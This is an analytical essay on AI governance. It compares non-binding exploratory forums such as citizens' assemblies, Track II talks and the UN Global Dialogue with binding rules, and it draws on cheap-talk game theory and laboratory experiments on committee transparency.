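# Separating exploratory discussion from binding decisions in setting norms for AI

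## What counts as exploring and what counts as deciding

A binding decision on the safety of artificial intelligence (AI) fixes a rule for someone. Parliaments make such decisions when they pass laws, states when they conclude treaties, technical committees when they approve standards, and companies that train AI models when they write down how those models should behave. Discussion precedes most of these decisions, and some of it takes place in exploratory forums, which are meetings or processes where participants may propose and test ideas without committing themselves or their organisations. Discussing rules first in such a forum may lead to better ones, because people may speak more freely when nobody can hold them to their words. But it may also use up time while the technology moves on, or mainly serve whoever organises and pays for it.

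### Pre-negotiation

Scholars of diplomacy call the talks that come before formal bargaining pre-negotiation, but they disagree about where it starts. *Negotiating in the Balkans* (Pantev, 2000) collects the competing definitions. For the political scientist I. William Zartman, pre-negotiation begins when at least one party considers negotiating and tells the others so, and it ends when all agree to formal talks or one drops the idea. Raymond Cohen's narrower definition covers only the preliminary contacts for a negotiation that the parties have already agreed to hold. The choice of definition matters a good deal when counting how often pre-negotiation succeeds.

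In Pantev's account, the parties value being able to take up a serious issue "without taking the risk of formal commitments". Before promising anything, they can work out what they would lose by making a concession and what they would lose if they failed. They can test whether the other side would answer a concession with one of its own or give nothing in return. They can also start preparing opinion at home, where a government that has spent years promising victory may need time to explain a compromise.

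Exploratory talks still shape the later bargaining. The political scientist Janice Gross Stein, whose five case studies Pantev summarises, found that pre-negotiation identified the participants and set broad limits on what followed. Even where it produced only a rough agenda, it established what would be excluded from the negotiations. *Pre-Negotiations* (Wakelin, 2012) describes an example from the Arab-Israeli conflict. The first round of preparatory contacts in 1977 involved eight parties, among them the Soviet Union, Syria and the Palestine Liberation Organisation (PLO). Israel refused to negotiate with the PLO, and by the end of September the PLO had been excluded. That round failed anyway. A second one, with a much narrower agenda and only Egypt and Israel as principals, led to the Camp David summit. The PLO lost its place before anyone had committed to anything, so a forum without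 binding power can still decide who gets to bargain later, and over what.

### Inventing and deciding

In their handbook *Getting to Yes* (1981), Roger Fisher and William Ury advise negotiators to separate inventing options from choosing among them. They argue that people who expect immediate criticism offer fewer ideas and settle early on one answer, and that an idea spoken aloud at the bargaining table sounds like an offer. They therefore recommend a separate brainstorming session with a rule against criticism, leaving evaluation for afterwards. They warn that when the two sides brainstorm together, there is an added risk that someone will mistake a passing thought for a concession. One of their remedies is to put forward at least two alternatives at once, including some that the speaker plainly could not accept, so that nobody takes any of them for a position.

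*Getting to Yes* advises negotiators to separate inventing options from deciding among them, which has a clear appeal for AI. If an engineer from an AI company wonders aloud in a drafting committee whether developers should halt training after a certain test result, the engineer may seem to have committed the company to doing so. In a session meant only for inventing, the same remark is just an idea to examine. But the book is a practitioners' manual based on experience and examples, and its advice assumes that the people who invent the options later choose among them. In most AI forums, different groups do the inventing and the deciding. Residents deliberate and a ministry decides, or scientists meet privately and governments decide. Options then have to be passed from one group to the other, and even good brainstorming doesn't ensure that they reach the people who decide.

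### The forums

A citizens' assembly is a group of residents, picked by lottery, who learn about an issue, discuss it and make recommendations. A public authority usually commissions the assembly and makes the final decision itself. The political theorist Landemore (2026), in *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI*, proposes an assembly on advanced AI that would be independent of both the leading companies and national governments. This independence would prevent a sponsor from interfering in the process, but it would also leave no obvious body obliged to respond to the assembly's recommendations.

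Alignment assemblies are a looser family of public processes, often partly online, that gather views on how AI should behave or how society should govern it. The Collective Intelligence Project (CIP), a nonprofit, named them. CIP's *Alignment Assemblies* describes pilots from 2023. In one, CIP and the AI company OpenAI asked the US public which risks from language models to measure and reduce. Another, with Taiwan's Ministry of Digital Affairs, covered policy towards generative AI. An assembly may produce a ranked list of concerns or a set of recommendations, and the partner organisation decides what to do with it.

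Public drafting of a model constitution is the variant closest to how AI models are made. A model constitution is a written list of principles that a company uses to train an AI model or to describe how it should behave. CIP and the AI company Anthropic asked a representative sample of about a thousand Americans to help write one, then trained a model on the result. The forum's product is already almost in the form of a rule, but the company still decides whether the text governs any model it sells.

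Track II diplomacy brings together people from rival countries, such as scientists, former officials and company staff, with no government taking part. Track 1.5 adds serving officials in a private capacity, and Track I is talks between governments. *Topics for track IIs* (Guest and Williams, 2024), which is mainly about the United States and China, suggests that Track II meetings could share safety practices, look for agreement on "red lines" that no developer should cross, and serve as a step towards new international institutions. The meetings typically produce a joint statement, a list of proposals, or just a better understanding of the other side. Governments and companies then act on the results or ignore them.

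Governments take part in a talk-only official body, but its terms of reference let them only discuss a subject, not negotiate commitments on it. The largest example is the UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance. Under the UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), it meets once a year for up to two days, is open to companies and civil society as well as states, and ends with a summary by its two co-chairs. The first session took place in Geneva in July 2026. EJIL: Talk!'s *Dialogue as Governance* (2026) puts attendance at more than 4,200, while CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs' Summary finally published* puts it at more than 3,000. States would have to make any binding rule elsewhere.

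Standards bodies also have an exploratory stage. Before a committee drafts a technical standard, experts, many of them company employees, may meet in study groups or workshops to ask whether a standard is needed and what it should cover. They produce a report, an outline or a proposal for new work. In the international bodies, national standards organisations later vote on the project and on the finished text. Exploring and deciding are less separate here than in any of the other forums discussed, and often the same people do both.

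### Degrees of binding force

Some norms are more binding than others. A treaty binds the states that join it, although enforcement between states is often weak. A law binds everyone it covers, usually with penalties. Once the EU cites a harmonised standard, a type of European technical standard, in its official journal, those who follow it are presumed to comply with the law. A company can choose not to follow the standard, but it must then find its own way to show that it meets the legal requirements, so many companies treat the standard as if it were compulsory. An ordinary voluntary standard binds only those who adopt it or whose customers write it into a contract. A company rule, such as a constitution for an AI model, is the least legally binding because the company that wrote it can usually rewrite it.

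A norm's legal rank is a poor guide to its practical effect. A treaty may wait years for ratification, while a company can train a new principle into a model and release it to millions of users within months. A forum that changes one company's rule may therefore alter the behaviour of AI systems sooner than one that contributes to a treaty, though the change is also easier to undo.

Some decisions fall between discussion and binding rules. *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* (Ziegler, 2026) reports that in November 2026 the 128 states parties to the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons failed to agree on a specific mandate to negotiate a legally binding ban on fully autonomous weapons. Such a mandate alone would not restrain any weapon maker, but that body cannot begin to negotiate a treaty without one. The Global Dialogue has a softer intermediate step.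 The co-chairs of its second session, which *The UN Has Built a Universal Forum for AI Governance* (Center on International Cooperation, 2026) dates to 3–4 May 2027, are to consult governments and agree "common understandings" on priority areas. These would carry more political weight than a co-chairs' summary but would not oblige any state to act.

### Four features that people run together

In ordinary speech an "informal" or "non-binding" meeting may have any of four features, and one does not imply another.

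No commitment means that nothing a participant says obliges them or their organisation to act. No attribution means that outsiders cannot learn who said what. The best-known device for this is the Chatham House Rule, named after the London policy institute. Under the Rule, participants are "free to use the information received", and may even publish the whole substance of the discussion, but they may not reveal the identity or affiliation of the speaker or of anyone else present. People often mistake this for a requirement of secrecy. Chatham House notes that organisers who find the Rule too weak may hold an event off the record.

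The lack of a public record is a separate feature, because a meeting can leave no minutes even though everyone knows who attended and what each of them argued. The last feature, no duty on anyone to respond, concerns the recipient of the ideas and not the speakers. Recommendations can require a response without being binding. In September 2026, *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), by the UK Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights, called for immediate government action on AI. The committee cannot make the government legislate, but the government has two months to respond. Similarly, under the OECD's *Good practice principles for deliberative processes for public decision making*, the authority that commissions a citizens' assembly should publicly commit to answering its recommendations or acting on them, and should then report on how it carries out those it accepts.

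| Forum | Does it commit anyone to a rule? | Names attached to remarks? | Public record? | Duty to respond? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UN Global Dialogue | No | Yes, for the delegations' published statements | Yes, including a co-chairs' summary | No; UN agencies receive only encouragement to consider the results |
| Meeting under the Chatham House Rule | Not settled by the Rule | No | Possible, without names | Not settled by the Rule |
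| Citizens' assembly on the OECD's principles | No | Depends on the design | Yes, with progress reports | Yes, by the authority's own public promise |
| UK parliamentary committee report | No | Usually, for witnesses | Yes | Yes, within two months |

The distinctions matter because each feature could have its own effects. If participants in a private workshop are unusually frank, it may be because nobody can quote them rather than because they aren't making commitments. A study of a committee that began publishing its transcripts is evidence of how records affect discussion, but it is weak evidence about a forum like the Global Dialogue, where delegations speak under their own names and put their statements online.

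### Candor, capture and downstream influence

We judge the forums by three standards. The first is candor, which means saying what one knows and doubts, even when it is awkward for oneself or one's employer. A company scientist shows candor by admitting that a safety test missed a fault. Talking more, or more pleasantly, does not count. Candor also carries risks that enthusiasts for private dialogue sometimes overlook. Guest and Williams warn that participants in US-China meetings might reveal how capable their country's AI systems are, perhaps deliberately, to build trust. They also warn that technical advice on making a model safer can help a rival make it more useful. They propose choosing topics where candor does little damage, such as lessons from regulation or how companies organise outside audits.

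Capture means that a participant, sponsor or industry steers a process towards its own interests and away from the process's stated purpose. Companies hold much of the relevant knowledge, so their presence alone does not prove capture. Stein's finding about what is kept out of discussion suggests checking who wrote the question, who chose the participants and which options never came up. A sponsor can get the result it wants at that stage without influencing any votes. The General Assembly's resolution offers modest protection by requiring candidates for the scientific panel that reports to the Dialogue to disclose conflicts of interest, and by requiring voluntary contributions from companies and other donors to be public. Disclosure makes capture easier to detect, but it does not stop a donor from shaping an agenda.

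Downstream influence is a change in a later binding decision that would not have happened without the exploratory forum. A minister's thanks or a citation in a preamble does not count. Nor does a sponsor's stated intention, such as the line in CIP's roadmap that the results of the OpenAI pilot "will be used to inform" model evaluations, release criteria and regulation. Adoption alone is not enough, because a government may accept only the recommendations that match what it had already planned.

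These criteria can conflict. Privacy may encourage candor but also keep outsiders from seeing that interested parties have captured a forum. A firm duty to respond may increase a forum's influence and so give interested parties more reason to try to steer it.

### The missing comparison

In the definition of influence, "would not have happened without" is the hardest part to establish. Nobody can observe the same dispute both with and without a forum, and forums are not assigned to disputes at random. Organisers need willing participants, who are more common where agreement was already likely.

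Comparing disputes that had a forum with those that didn't can make forums look effective when they aren't, because organisers may choose disputes that are easier to settle. Suppose there are 100 disputes over AI rules. In 40 easy ones, the parties are close and 80 per cent will end in agreement with or without a forum. In the 60 hard ones, the parties are far apart and only 10 per cent will. If organisers hold forums on 30 of the easy disputes and 10 of the hard ones, 25 of the 40 disputes with a forum end in agreement, or about 63 per cent. Only 13 of the 60 without one do, or about 22 per cent. The agreement rate is nearly three times as high with a forum, even though the forums had no effect.

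Success rates can also understate how much exploratory talks help. Track II meetings sometimes start because official talks have broken down, so their organisers take on the hardest cases. Cohen's narrow definition also skews the count, because it limits pre-negotiation to cases where the parties have already agreed to negotiate and leaves out attempts that failed before that point. Zartman's definition includes them, so it is better for judging whether exploratory talk works. But Zartman, as Wakelin quotes him, also calls pre-negotiation a phase "without which the negotiation would not have taken place", and nobody can observe what would have happened without it. For example, the agenda narrowed between the failed contacts of 1977 and the Camp David summit, but Egypt's president Anwar Sadat also flew to Jerusalem in that period, so we cannot separate the effects of the two.

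Researchers can partly get around this problem. In a laboratory, they can randomly assign some groups to talk before choosing and others to choose without talking, though the stakes are small and the tasks simple. In the field, they can look for a committee whose rules on secrecy or procedure changed for reasons unrelated to its business, and compare its conduct before and after. Neither method is available for most AI forums, so researchers have to rely on documents showing that a proposal was absent from the official drafts before the forum met, then appeared in the forum's report and in the final rule. Ideally, they would also have testimony from an official who took the proposal from the forum to the rule's drafters. Even with all this evidence, the proposal might have reached the final rule without the forum.

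## What game theory predicts about talk that binds no one

Records of real forums rarely show what would have happened without them, but game theory offers an independent reason to expect that talk works, and some idea of where. Game theorists study a simplified exploratory forum, called cheap talk, in which messages commit nobody, can't be verified, and don't directly affect anyone's payoff. In the basic models, people lie whenever lying benefits them. If talk still improves decisions under those conditions, an exploratory forum doesn't have to rely on its participants' goodwill.

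Each prediction below is an equilibrium, meaning a set of strategies, one for each player, in which no player would gain by being the only one to change strategy.

### When a listener can believe a costless claim

Farrell and Rabin (1996), in *Cheap Talk*, imagine a worker, Sally, who knows whether her ability is high or low, and an employer, Rayco, which thinks the two equally likely. Rayco has a demanding job and an undemanding one. In the first version, Sally prefers the demanding job if her ability is high and the undemanding one if it is low. Both sides gain if her job suits her ability and get nothing otherwise. Sally tells Rayco her ability, and Rayco believes her, because being given the wrong job would hurt her too.

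Suppose instead that the demanding job pays better and Sally wants it whatever her ability. Both types of Sally would claim high ability, so Rayco learns nothing from the claim. It still thinks the two types are equally likely and assigns the undemanding job, which gives it 1.5 on average in Farrell and Rabin's numbers, against 0.5 for the demanding one. Because a less able Sally would make the same claim, the able Sally loses a job she would have done well. An AI company with a safe model is in the same position if a company with an unsafe one would offer identical assurances. To convince a regulator, it has to do something that a company with an unsafe model would be reluctant to do, such as opening the model to outside testers.

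A listener can test a claim by asking whether the speaker would want it believed only if it were true. Farrell and Rabin call a claim that passes this test self-signalling.

Even honest talk can fail, because there is always an equilibrium in which the listener ignores everything and the speaker therefore has no reason to say anything informative. Farrell and Rabin find this absurd between people who share a language and have no reason to deceive each other, but it is less absurd in politics. If officials regard a forum's reports as public relations, they won't read them, and participants who expect that have little reason to take care over what they say.

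People may also keep quiet. In another of Farrell and Rabin's examples, Sally knows which of two tasks is worth doing. If she tells Rayco, it will believe her and hire her for that task at a modest salary. If she doesn't, its best choice is to hire her as a well-paid manager and let her decide, so she says nothing. A developer that knows which safety tests miss faults may similarly withhold this knowledge to get a seat on the body that designs the tests. Low candor in a forum may therefore take the form of silence, with no false statement to catch.

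### How much a biased developer can tell a regulator

Most real situations lie between Sally's two cases. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) shows that when a better-informed speaker and a decision-maker want similar but not identical things, the speaker in effect reports only which of several ranges the truth lies in.

In one model, a developer knows the amount of latitude, *t*, that is safe for its AI system, on a scale from 0 (none) to 1 (complete freedom). The regulator knows only that every value is equally likely. The regulator wants to allow *t*, while the developer wants *t* + *b*, where *b* is the developer's bias. Each side's loss is the square of the distance between the latitude the regulator allows and the latitude that side wants. Both agree that a safer system should get more latitude, but not on how much.

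The regulator cannot rely on exact reports. If it believed every number, the developer would add *b* to it, and if it subtracted something to compensate, the developer would add that too. The regulator can rely on vaguer messages, because they leave the developer only large exaggerations to choose from, and a large exaggeration may bring more latitude than the developer wants.

The cut points between the ranges follow from a short calculation, which a lecture from MIT OpenCourseWare sets out:

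1. On hearing that *t* lies in a certain range, the regulator allows the midpoint, which is its best guess.
2. A developer whose *t* falls exactly on a cut point must be indifferent between the message below and the message above. Otherwise developers just to one side of the cut would switch messages. So its preferred amount, *t* + *b*, must lie halfway between the two midpoints.
3. If the range below runs from *p* to *t* and the range above from *t* to *q*, this means *t* + *b* = (*p* + 2*t* + *q*)/4. Rearranged, *q* − *t* = (*t* − *p*) + 4*b*. Each range is 4*b* longer than the one before.
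4. With *N* messages and a first range of length *x*, the lengths must add up to 1, so *Nx* + 2*bN*(*N* − 1) = 1. The first range has a positive length only if *b* is less than 1/[2*N*(*N* − 1)].

Two messages therefore require a bias below 1/4, three a bias below 1/12 and four a bias below 1/24. Suppose *b* is 1/20. With three messages, 3*x* + 0.6 = 1, so *x* is about 0.133, and the later ranges have lengths of about 0.333 and 0.533. Four messages are impossible because *x* would have to be −0.05, so the maximum is three.

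| What the developer reports | Range of safe latitude | What the regulator allows |
|---|---|---|
| Little is safe | 0 to 0.133 | 0.067 |
| A moderate amount is safe | 0.133 to 0.467 | 0.300 |
| A lot is safe | 0.467 to 1 | 0.733 |

Suppose a developer's safe latitude is 0.10 but it wants 0.15. An honest report gets it 0.067, and the next higher report gets it 0.300. Because 0.067 is closer to 0.15, the developer reports honestly. If the bias (the gap between the latitude the developer wants and the safe latitude) is 1/4 or more, no such arrangement holds and the regulator learns nothing.

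Three coarse messages help both sides considerably. Without any talk, the regulator would always allow 0.5, with an average loss of 0.083. The three messages cut that loss by about 81 per cent, to 0.016. The developer's average loss also falls, from 0.086 to 0.018. The developer cannot shift the average decision in its favour, because the regulator knows its bias and corrects for it, so it gains only from a decision that better fits the facts.

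The ranges also differ in size. "Little is safe" narrows the possibilities to about an eighth of the scale, while "a lot is safe" leaves more than half of it open. So a regulator learns much more from a company's admission of a problem than from its reassurance. A vague report from a forum of companies and officials may be as precise as the participants' interests allow, even with a better chair. Organisers can do more by picking subjects on which the bias is small, which is roughly what Guest and Williams recommend for US-China meetings, though their concern is leaks.

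The regulator can discount a company's statements properly only if it knows *b*. A company that hides its commercial stake in a rule makes its statements harder to interpret, which is a reason to require disclosure of interests in an exploratory forum even though the forum decides nothing.

Privacy doesn't always make a speaker more candid in these models either. Goltsman and Pavlov (2008), in *How to Talk to Multiple Audiences*, extend the Crawford-Sobel model to two listeners and find cases where a speaker can inform both in public but neither in private. For example, a company speaking privately might have reason to understate its model's power to a regulator and overstate it to investors. If both are listening, either distortion helps the company with one audience but hurts it with the other.

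### Saying what one will do

People in forums also talk about their intentions. If two friends want to dine together and don't much care where, one of them can settle it by saying "I'm off to Eatery 2." Farrell and Rabin point out that this message is also self-committing, meaning that once the other friend believes it, the speaker has every reason to carry it out.

A promise to cooperate in a prisoner's dilemma fails both tests. In Farrell and Rabin's version, two partners choose between high and low effort on a joint project. Each earns 7 if both work hard and 6 if neither does, but one who slacks while the other works earns 8 and leaves the other with 5. Each earns more by slacking whatever the other does, so a promise of hard work changes nothing. Two AI developers are in the same position if each would profit from skimping on safety tests whatever the other did. A binding rule can get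 them out of it by penalizing skimping, which talk alone cannot do.

Theorists disagree about the cases in between. Suppose two hunters earn 9 each if both hunt stag and 7 each if both hunt rabbits. If only one hunts stag, he earns nothing and the other earns 8. Each does best to hunt stag if he expects the other to do the same. But the game theorist Robert Aumann argued that even a hunter who plans to hunt rabbits would want the other to hunt stag, so the promise "I will hunt stag" is not credible. Farrell and Rabin see merit in this argument but still suspect that talk would do much to help the hunters coordinate.

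Talk can help more clearly when each party is unsure whether the others will find it worthwhile to take part. Dean's (2017) lecture notes, also called *Cheap Talk*, describe a group of villagers whose hunt succeeds only if everybody joins. Success is worth 1 to each villager, and each privately knows a personal cost of hunting, which may be slightly more than 1. Without talk, villagers with costs near 1 stay at home because someone else might. This makes success less likely, so more villagers stay at home, until nobody hunts. If the villagers first hold one non-binding round of "yes" or "no", everyone with a cost below 1 says yes, and they all hunt if the answer is unanimous. With ten villagers and costs spread evenly between 0 and 1.05, the hunt goes ahead about 61 per cent of the time. Ten AI companies considering a shared safety test that is useful only if all of them adopt it could hold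 the same kind of straw poll without signing an agreement.

Non-binding talk can also do harm. Farrell and Rabin note that when one of two competing firms proposes that both cut output, the proposal isn't fully credible, yet experiments and common sense suggest that such talk helps firms collude. AI companies could likewise use a forum for coordinating on safety to collude against their customers.

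### Talk before a bargain

*Cheap talk can matter in bargaining* (Farrell and Gibbons, 1989) shows how non-binding talk before a negotiation can be informative, even though every buyer wants to seem reluctant and every seller wants to seem indifferent to selling. In the model, the two sides first say whether they are keen and then, if it seems worthwhile, make serious offers. Admitting keenness weakens a party's position on price but makes negotiation more likely to go ahead. A buyer with much to gain from a deal will admit to being keen and accept a worse price to avoid losing it, while a buyer with little to gain would rather risk having no deal. The seller can therefore infer something from the buyer's words about how much the buyer stands to gain.

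Sale listings show a similar trade-off. *Cheap Talk, Round Numbers, and the Economics of Negotiation* compares items priced at multiples of $100 with items at nearby, more precise prices. Round-priced items drew offers that were 5 to 8 per cent lower but came 6 to 11 days sooner, and the items were 3 to 5 per cent more likely to sell. In the paper's interpretation, a round price signals that the seller is eager to sell.

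Preliminary talk can therefore change which bargains take place and on what terms, but it needn't make the two sides better off in total. Tucker-Foltz and Zeckhauser (2026), in *Cheap Talk in Bilateral Trade*, prove that talk beforehand benefits neither side when a seller offers one buyer a single good at a posted price and their valuations are independent. A buyer would send any message that lowered the price, however much they valued the good, so the seller would learn nothing from it.

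The result changes when there is more than price to discuss. In their example, a dealer has one car, red or blue, which cost $30. Half the buyers are sticklers, who will pay $40 for their favourite colour and nothing for the other. The rest are enthusiasts, who will pay $48 for their favourite and $46 for the other. If nobody talks, the dealer charges $46 and expects a profit of $8, and the average buyer gains $0.50. If buyers instead name their favourite colour before they learn which car the dealer has, the dealer drops the price to $40 when the colour matches, because a stickler might now buy too, and charges $46 when it doesn't. The dealer's expected profit rises to $9 and the average buyer's gain to $2. An enthusiast who named the wrong colour would do no better on average.

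Tucker-Foltz and Zeckhauser find similar gains when there are several goods and when parties deal with each other repeatedly. For AI rules, this favours exploratory talks that cover a package, such as audit access, reporting deadlines and liability, over talks about one number that each side wants higher or lower. Parties can safely reveal which items matter most to them, but not how far they would give way on a single item.

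### Committees, markets and the cost of waiting

When firms choose a technical standard, everyone gains if products work together, but each firm would like its own design to win. *Coordination Through Committees and Markets* (Farrell and Saloner, 1988) compares three ways of choosing a standard.

In a committee, firms talk before anyone makes an irrevocable choice. Each argues for its own design and holds out until another gives in, which game theorists call a war of attrition. Under market leadership, one firm commits to its design without any talks and the others follow, but if two firms commit to different designs at the same moment, they end up incompatible. Farrell and Saloner found that the committee took longer but achieved coordination more often, and that it did better overall even after they counted the value of speed.

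Their mixed system did better still. Firms kept talking, but any of them could commit to a design in the market on its own, so a deadlock in the committee no longer had to delay everyone. For AI, this suggests that a company that publishes its own testing rules while a standards committee is still deliberating may be helping the committee.

Farrell and Simcoe (2009) point out in *Choosing the Rules for Consensus Standardization* that tossing a coin immediately does better than the committee in the symmetric version of the 1988 model. But proposals in that model don't differ in quality, so Farrell and Simcoe add quality, which each sponsor knows only for its own proposal. Sponsors of better proposals hold out longer because they gain more from winning, so the better proposal wins. Holding out delays the decision, and the delay grows with vested interest, which is how much more a firm gains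 if its own proposal wins than if an equally good rival does.

Suppose, in their formula, that quality is equally likely to take any value between 0 and 1, that winners gain twice as much as losers from the same standard, and that firms discount the future at 10 per cent a year. A firm with a proposal of quality 0.5 then holds out for about 2.9 years, by which time the delay has reduced the standard's value by a quarter. If winners gain only 10 per cent more than losers, the same firm concedes after about three and a half months. If winners gain nothing extra, both firms want the better proposal to win and can settle the matter by talking.

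A neutral participant who can break the deadlock often gets a better result than either the coin toss or a committee with no time limit, even without knowing which proposal is better. In the high-stakes case above, the best time to step in and pick at random is after about 14 months, when the weakest proposals have dropped out. Farrell and Simcoe suggest that a government agency could do this by setting a deadline for a binding decision and accepting any consensus reached before it.

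Their work also supports exploring early. Farrell and Simcoe (2011), in *Four Paths to Compatibility*, observe that standards bodies can avoid deadlock by starting before firms have committed to rival designs. The drawback is that companies have little reason to contribute technology before they see a market for it, so early work leans heavily on universities and government laboratories. An exploratory stage held after companies have built their products may come too late to avoid the fight and simply make it longer. (The section on standards bodies takes up measured delays.)

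In these models waiting hurts everyone, because both firms prefer either standard to having none. But a party that likes things as they are can gain from delay itself. *Four Paths to Compatibility* notes that firms may try to block or postpone a standard if a rival is further ahead in implementing it. Similarly, a company that already sells an AI system free of any rule loses nothing from another year of discussion and may earn a great deal from it. It has good reason to attend every meeting and propose further study, and none to concede.

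### Predictions that evidence could contradict

The models imply that exploratory talk should help most where the parties mainly need to coordinate. AI companies choosing a common format for incident reports would probably accept any sensible format that the others used, so a few meetings might be enough. Talk should help less where the parties are dividing a gain, such as deciding who pays for outside audits or whose test becomes the official one. In those cases, talk can convey rough information, and it can do more when several issues are under discussion, but the parties will spend much of the time arguing. Talk alone should achieve little where one side gains from delay. In a pure contest, where one side's gain is the other's loss, MIT OpenCourseWare's *Cheap Talk* slides state that every equilibrium leaves the players no better or worse off than if their messages carried no information.

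Experimenters can test this ordering by letting some groups talk and others not, then changing the payoffs. In real negotiations, we would expect parties to agree early on formats and definitions and slowly on costs, and those who profit under the current rules to ask for more discussion. If non-binding talk worked as well in a prisoner's dilemma as in a coordination problem, the models would be missing something important about how people behave.

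Cheap-talk models leave out several things, including the possibility that someone has a new idea during the discussion. The regulator in Crawford and Sobel's model knows every possible decision from the start and lacks only one fact, whereas Fisher and Ury recommend brainstorming because negotiators haven't yet thought of the best option. If a forum's main product is a safety test that nobody had imagined, cheap-talk theory is little help in judging the forum's value.

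The model also holds preferences fixed. In a real forum, a company scientist may come to share the regulator's worries, which would make *b* smaller. But officials may also come to want what the industry wants after a year of friendly workshops. Communication would then improve while the rule got worse, and this form of capture would count as a success in a model that measures only how well the two sides understand each other.

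Outsiders can check some claims about AI, unlike the claims in cheap-talk models. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* distinguishes cheap-talk models in the Crawford-Sobel tradition from models in which people can withhold information but cannot lie. The second kind fits a forum better when outsiders can rerun a developer's safety test. Speakers may also care about their reputations, as in models of committee members who want to look competent.

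Perhaps the most doubtful assumption is that people lie whenever it benefits them. Farrell and Rabin concede that real people seem to lie less, and to question one another less, than game theory predicts. Even a slight reluctance to lie could matter. *Information Transmission with Cheap and Almost-Cheap Talk* (Kartik, 2004) adds a small penalty for misreporting to Crawford and Sobel's model and finds that the most informative equilibrium survives, while babbling survives only if no more informative equilibrium exists. *How Communication Improves Efficiency in Bargaining Games*, by Valley, Thompson and colleagues, reports experiments in which pairs who talked before bargaining captured more of the available gains than any equilibrium allows, especially when they met face to face.

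## Laboratory experiments on non-binding talk

Goeree and Yariv (2011), in *An Experimental Study of Collective Deliberation*, compared committees that discussed a decision before voting with committees that voted without discussion. They also varied whether members' interests agreed or conflicted, and whether a decision needed a simple majority, a two-thirds majority or a unanimous vote. Without discussion, the three voting rules led to significantly different decisions, much as game theory predicts. With discussion, the voting rule mattered far less, and decisions became more efficient under all three.

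For a body that sets AI standards, this suggests that time for open discussion may matter more than the choice between majority rule and consensus. But nobody outside the group was judging Goeree and Yariv's participants, while experts on a real committee have employers, colleagues and sometimes the public watching them.

### A committee with an audience

Fehrler and Hughes (2018), in *How Transparency Kills Information Aggregation*, added an observer. Two committee members decide whether to keep the status quo or change it, and a change needs both votes. Each choice is equally likely to be right, and each member has private evidence about which one is. In the version that Fehrler and Hughes tested, a quarter of members are strong, meaning their evidence is always right, and the rest are weak, meaning theirs is right 55 per cent of the time. Members know their own ability but not their colleague's.

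The members first hold a non-binding straw poll, in which both simultaneously say which way their evidence points or decline to say. They can then tell each other how good their evidence is. Finally, they cast binding votes. Each member's earnings rise with how likely the observer thinks it is that the member is strong, much as an expert's career may depend on looking competent. A correct decision earns them nothing in itself. The observer always learns in the end which choice was right, but the disclosure rule determines what else the observer sees.

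Under secrecy, the observer sees only the committee's decision. The two members share the credit or the blame, so neither has a reason to mislead the other. If at least one of them is strong, the committee gets the answer right. Both are weak in about 56 per cent of committees (0.75 × 0.75). Those committees are wrong 45 per cent of the time if they choose at random when their evidence conflicts. The overall error rate is therefore about 25 per cent, whichever choice is right.

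Under full publicity, the observer also sees the straw poll, the chat and each vote. Suppose a weak member has evidence for the status quo and a colleague has just reported evidence for change. Because the colleague might be strong, the weak member should now think that change is right with a probability of about 62 per cent. But strong members never switch sides, because their evidence is never wrong, so anyone who switches between the straw poll and the vote reveals that they are weak. A weak member who sticks to the status quo still has a 38 per cent chance of turning out right and looking strong, so sticking is better for that member.

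If everyone reasons like this, the committee adopts change only when both members' evidence favoured it from the start. It misses 56 per cent of the cases where change is right, but abandons the status quo in only 11 per cent of the cases where the status quo is right.

In the last regime, the observer sees how each member voted but not the discussion. A weak member can then change sides after the discussion without the observer knowing. If members share as much as they can, the model predicts the same error rates as under secrecy.

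### What the students did

Fehrler and Hughes ran the experiment in Zurich in May 2013 with 132 students, each of whom took part under only one of the three regimes. A coin toss determined which of two jars was in use, and the committees had to identify it. The blue jar, which stood for the status quo, held 11 blue balls and 9 red ones, and the red jar held 11 red and 9 blue. Strong members received a ball of the jar's colour, and weak members received a ball drawn from the jar at random.

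The experiment lasted 20 rounds, each with a new group of two members and one observer. After the straw poll, the members had 90 seconds to chat before they voted. The observer then estimated the probability that a member was strong, and earned more if the estimate was accurate. The member's pay rose with the observer's estimate.

| What the observer saw | Wrong decisions when change was right (predicted) | Wrong decisions when the status quo was right (predicted) | Wrong decisions overall (predicted) |
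|---|---|---|---|
| The group's decision only | 25.8% (25.3%) | 28.3% (25.3%) | 27.0% (25.3%) |
| Talk and votes | 50.7% (56.1%) | 15.8% (11.4%) | 33.3% (33.8%) |
| Votes only | 46.1% (25.3%) | 15.5% (25.3%) | 30.8% (25.3%) |

These figures are from Fehrler and Hughes's 2016 draft, and the observed rates are the same in their 2015 draft. The abstract of the published article also reports "sharply different committee error rates than under secrecy".

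Publicity nearly doubled errors when change was the right decision and cut them by almost half when the status quo was right. Both differences are statistically significant. The gap in overall errors, 33.3 per cent against 27.0, is much less certain, because each figure has a standard error of more than three points. A fairer measure compares each regime's results with what its committees could have achieved by pooling all their evidence. The shortfall was 1 percentage point under secrecy, 9 under full publicity and about 6 when only votes were public.

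So the title overstates the case against openness. Publicity made committees in this experiment cautious, and whether that is bad depends on which mistake does more harm. With these numbers, the model implies that people should prefer publicity if they consider a wrong change more than about 2.2 times as bad as a missed one. Suppose a committee must agree unanimously before a company may release a powerful AI model. Recording its discussions would lead it to block more safe models and release fewer unsafe ones, which a regulator might gladly accept. If the committee must instead agree unanimously before any safety rule takes effect, recording would leave more dangers without a rule.

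Members were less candid in the chats under full publicity than under secrecy. Under secrecy, more than 90 per cent said whether they were strong or weak, and almost none of them lied. Under full publicity, only half said which they were. Four-fifths of those claimed to be strong, and about half of these claims were false. One participant told a colleague, "You can really give up on the chat." When a colleague reported the opposite colour and claimed to be strong, weak members always switched under secrecy, but did so less than half the time under full publicity.

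Even so, people were more honest in public than the model predicts. Under the model, no weak member should vote against their own straw-poll answer when the observer can see both, but about 31 per cent did. When the colleague had claimed to be strong, switching lowered a weak member's rating by only about four percentage points, a difference that could be chance. Some of these students may have disliked lying, or wanted the group to get the answer right.

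### Private talk followed by public votes

In the experiment, the votes-only regime, with private talk followed by public votes, had almost the same error rates as full publicity. The model had predicted that it would do as well as full secrecy. This is the most important result for anyone designing an exploratory forum. The arrangement is often recommended so that experts can speak freely and still answer for their decisions, and the US Federal Reserve's interest-rate committee worked roughly this way before 1993.

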